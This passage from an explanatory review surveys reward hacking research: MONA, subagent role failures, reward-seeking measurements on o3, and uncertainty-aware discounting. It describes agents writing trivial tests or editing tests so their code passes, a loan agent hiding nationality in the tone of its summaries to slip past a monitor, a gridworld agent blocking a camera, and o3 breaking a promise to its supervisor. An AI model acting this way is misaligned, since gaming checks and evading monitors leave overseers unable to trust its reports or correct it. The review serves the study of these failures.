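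Lyu and colleagues found a similar small gain at about three times the cost when they used Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5. They didn't test Kimi, and their tasks are much less suited to parallel work than filling in a table from the web. Their results are a reason to doubt that rewarding an orchestrator for creating subagents suits every kind of task, and to remove that reward before training ends.

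### When subagents don't follow their roles

Even a well-designed division of labour fails if the subagents don't do their assigned jobs. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents in such systems often follow a general idea of a good response, learned in training, rather than the goal of their role. For example, an agent told to check someone else's work may approve it too easily, and one told to pass on full results may send a short summary.

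They model this as an inference problem, in which each agent must work out what its role requires from its instructions and the conversation. Two agents that start with nearly the same assumptions and receive nearly the same information will usually act alike. Suppose the roles of a writer and a checker call for different actions, but the two act differently at most 10% of the time. Then in at least 90% of cases, at least one of them is doing the wrong thing.

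Their remedy is a small separate model that reads the record of the work so far and gives each agent feedback specific to its role. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of data-analysis questions, a single agent scored 15.2%, a group of agents scored 10.5%, and a group with this feedback scored 35.6%. Having the agents review their own work was less reliable, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it lowered the same model's score from 40.0% to 16.7%. The gains are consistent with the proposed cause but don't establish it, since good feedback could help for other reasons. The models are also old now.

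The argument applies to Kimi's design because frozen subagents get no training for their roles. Only the orchestrator's written instructions distinguish a fact checker from a researcher. Training on the final result gives the orchestrator an incentive to write clearer instructions, but it can't make a subagent follow them.

### What other companies disclose

Zhang reviewed public information on such systems up to May 4, 2026, and found only one company, Moonshot, that had disclosed training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how Codex and Claude Code divide work among agents, but not whether they train the models to do so, so outsiders can't tell whether those orchestrators were ever rewarded for creating subagents. Moonshot's account omits the values of λ₁ and λ₂ and how quickly they fell.

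By August 2026, Moonshot's product ran on a newer model, Kimi K3, and could use up to 300 subagents, compared with 100 at launch. Moonshot still describes keeping the subagents frozen and rewarding the orchestrator for the final result, parallel work and completed subtasks.

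## MONA: taking the long view out of the reward

Moonshot phased out the reward terms that its orchestrator could exploit, and Carroll and colleagues penalised recommenders for shifting users' preferences. Both remedies require designers to know which behaviour to guard against. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method for cases in which nobody knows this. The method trains each step only on its immediate reward and on how useful an overseer expects it to be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect that step's training.

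In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the long view comes from an overseer rather than from a learned value estimate or a long-run reward, as in most of the systems described so far. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgements or a hand-written formula.

### The two objectives

| Training method | What the action at step i should maximise, on average |
|---|---|
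| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … |
| MONA | rᵢ + approvalᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without observing the action's consequences. Approval gives the agent an incentive to do groundwork that helps only later in the task. Ordinary training with γ = 0 would be just as short-sighted as MONA but would not provide that incentive.

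The quality of the approval limits how well the agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value that the best policy would achieve from the next state, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value that some expert would achieve, MONA's agent earns at least as much reward as the expert and, unlike an agent trained by pure imitation, may earn more.

### What training no longer reinforces

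A single-step reward hack is one undesired action that earns a high reward, while a multi-step hack is an undesired strategy that depends on two or more steps, none of which would produce the high return alone.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and part of its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. Correct tests earn 0.1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program passes all the trivial tests, for a reward of 1, but only 70% of the thorough ones, for 0.7. Under ordinary training with γ = 1, trivial tests are worth 1.1 and thorough tests 0.8, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both are worth 0.1, because the program's score doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests.

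Because of this tie, MONA also doesn't push the agent towards thorough tests. An agent that already tended to write trivial tests would keep doing so unless the overseer gave thorough ones more approval.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for recommenders, to state the general result. Under ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence all of them. Under MONA, the arrows stop at the reward and approval for the current step. The agent can still gain by influencing that reward and approval, for example by making a useless action look promising to the overseer.

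MONA therefore does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The coding agent can still write a program that recognises each test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem, and a chatbot can still flatter a user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, and recommend combining MONA with better ways of evaluating individual actions.

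MONA doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. An agent can stumble into one if the first step earns a high immediate reward. A language model might also pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training, even if MONA never rewarded them.

### Code with self-written tests

The first experiment used the coding task from the example above. The agent, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain language, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted a tenth as much as the score for passing the tests. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

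Under ordinary training, the agent learned the hack of writing correct tests that all had the same answer, so a program could pass them without solving the problem. Across ten training runs per method, ordinarily trained agents earned more reward than MONA's agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The paper plots these scores without listing final values.

Both methods used the same rewards, and agents tried the multi-step hack under both. Only ordinary training reinforced the hack, because only it passed the program's score back to the test-writing step.

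### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in that text. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. An agent could therefore score much better by conveying nationality in the text without the monitor detecting it.

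Agents from ordinary training learned to do this through the tone of their summaries, and then used that tone to decide. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the correct decision was to accept her, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income.

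Over five runs per method, agents from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while MONA's agents scored about as high as is possible without it. The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both, so it did not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the researchers swapped nationalities while leaving the rest of each application and the correct answer unchanged. The swap greatly reduced the scores of the agents from ordinary training and had no effect on the scores of MONA's agents.

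Farquhar and colleagues conclude that designers who train against a monitor should avoid full-horizon training unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. Their data support only part of this. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to pass information that a monitor misses, but not that the monitor's penalty caused this.

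Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including encoding their price limits in their opening bids, but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Training over a long horizon rewards this kind of coordination, but agents don't always learn it.

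### The camera gridworld

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 14, their returns are 0.94 and 1.86.

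Here the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. The researchers computed the agent's policy by value iteration, described earlier, in which each extra sweep extends the horizon by one step. The agent pushed in one box as intended when the horizon was one step, but it blocked the camera when the horizon was long enough.

They then added noise to the approval. With poor approval and a one-step horizon, the agent often failed to complete the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored the intended behaviour, and the hack appeared only at still longer horizons. An intermediate horizon can therefore work better than pure MONA when the overseer's foresight is poor. But designers who can't detect the hack wouldn't know at what horizon it starts.

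A longer horizon doesn't always increase the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the option that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, which the table lists from safest to least safe.

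| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
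| Finishes the task personally and observes the result | The action may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator return |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. They also tested a version of the fourth on the loan task, with a frozen copy of the model as the overseer. The copy made a decision from each rewritten application, and its score became the approval for the rewriting. The hack returned even though the training was short-sighted. Because the approval depended on outcomes, the agent learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

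*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) starts from the public code for the camera gridworld and replaces the ideal approval with a learned one. The learned approval is one model's estimate of the probability that a step belongs to the intended behaviour, minus another model's estimate of the probability that it belongs to a hack. The study is designed to compare this with ordinary training and with perfect, noisy and deliberately wrong approval. Learned approval is more realistic than a value function taken from a policy that already behaves well. But a model that recognises hacks needs examples of them, which partly removes MONA's main advantage, that nobody has to know what the hack looks like.

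The size of a step matters as much as the source of the approval. If the coding agent wrote its tests and program in one turn and received one reward at the end, the whole hack would fit in a single step and MONA would reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, such steps might have to be very short.

### What MONA gives up

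Because MONA doesn't maximise the total reward, its agents will usually earn less of it than agents from ordinary training. This is a real loss when the reward is exactly what the designers want, as the reward for winning is in Go, because there is no reward hacking to prevent. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' view would have disapproved of the move, so MONA would probably never have taught it.

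Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They judged that developers could still notice hacks and correct the reward before serious harm occurred. They expected MONA to become more useful as agents learned strategies that people could not evaluate. How soon that happens depends partly on the factors that make reward hacking worse.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

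Early evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulators, covering road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In four of the five cases of reward hacking mentioned earlier, as the networks grew, the true reward fell suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

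In one case, a self-driving car had to join a busy motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. If 19 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 28.5, which is higher than if all 20 drove at 27, but the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

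The type of fault seemed to matter, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The true reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, and in three of the four where the proxy replaced or omitted a goal, as when speed replaced journey time. It also fell in the ninth case, where the proxy measured speed on only part of the road.

Greater capability sometimes helped. In *Riverraid*, a proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game.

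Pan and colleagues gave each agent a policy network and a value network of the same size, so their results don't show whether better actions or better value estimates led to the hacks. Neither their agents nor the language models in the studies below are known to have separate slow and fast layers, so the evidence is about faulty rewards in general rather than hierarchies.

### Training that increases reward-seeking

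A trained agent can also learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards, a tendency called reward-seeking. The grader is the automated process that scores the agent's outputs. A reward-seeking agent behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions unless it believes the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create that difference artificially. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

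(rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the leadership prefers it)

They first tried describing only one party's preference, but models inferred that the other parties shared it. They also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and choose the answer it expects testers to like.

Researchers checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader.

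They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Point in training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
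|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so those documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, and the early version was much less sensitive to that belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

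The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version followed the grader's preference more than the early version did, regardless of whose preference conflicted with it. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that training increased the grader's influence specifically, not just the model's responsiveness to documents.

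Training that rewards hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. For one coding style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of it from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. That counts against the idea that such training always increases reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

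MONA also gives only limited protection against reward-seeking. It removes the incentive to prepare a hack for a later step, but a reward-seeking model would still benefit from actions that merely look useful to the overseer whose approval counts toward its reward.

### Which pressures make a trait more common

A simple explanation of these results is selection. Training makes a pattern of reasoning more common if attempts that contain it earn more reward. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If the model learns to imitate its successful attempts, the share that includes this reasoning rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or about 12%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches about 41% after ten rounds of this training.

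A trick that works on one kind of task helps only there, while thinking about the grader can help on nearly any task. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a mathematical toy model, therefore suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate raises the variety required by about the same factor. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but not that real training follows it.

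Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are trying to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that they verified it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that measurements would give people a common basis for testing arguments that are now mostly qualitative, and help developers address the cause of a misaligned trait instead of its symptoms.

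For a slow layer, this kind of analysis could help separate two explanations of a bad habit. The habit might earn reward itself, or it might spread because it tends to accompany something else that does. Changing the reward for the habit would address the cause only in the first case.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

MONA shortens the horizon and leaves the reward as it is. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, keeps the long horizon and gives less weight to values that seem unreliable. Five value estimators score each action, and three simulated annotators rate its reward. The agent then chooses the action with the highest adjusted score:

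score = μ / (1 + λ·(α·σₘ + β·σₕ))

Here μ is the estimators' average, σₘ measures how much the estimators disagree and σₕ measures how much the annotators disagree. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. If all three are 1, an action with μ = 12, σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 2 scores 12/4 = 3. An action with μ = 6, σₘ = 0.2 and σₕ = 0.1 scores 6/1.3, or about 4.6, so the agent chooses it despite its lower average value.

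Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent should reach a goal worth 10, but the proxy also rewards visits to three traps. The table covers the last 100 training episodes. DQN is a standard method, and CQL is one of the cautious methods that Seo and colleagues tested on robots.

| Method | Trap visits | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,289.5 | 165.87 |
| CQL | 4,366.6 | 169.03 |
| Uncertainty-aware discounting | 274.0 | 1.23 |

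The new method reduced trap visits by 93.6% compared with DQN. In a separate comparison on a grid of the same size, visits fell from 141 to 10, so the percentage reduction is more informative than the counts.

Singha attributes the drop in mean reward to the agent avoiding the traps, but this doesn't explain all of it. Reaching the goal earns 10, so a mean of 1.23 suggests that the agent often failed to get there, unless step penalties or discounting lowered the recorded reward. An agent that stood still would also avoid traps, so counting visits to the goal would better test whether the method preserves useful behaviour.

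The formula also works as intended only when values are positive. An action worth −12 with the same disagreements of 1 and 2 would score −3 and beat an action worth −6 with no uncertainty. Singha's proof that more uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive value.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where estimators or annotators disagree. In the loan experiment, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, so well-trained estimators would have had little reason to disagree about that decision's value. The method would then have done little to prevent the hack, whereas MONA removed the incentive for it without requiring anyone to suspect that the reward was wrong.
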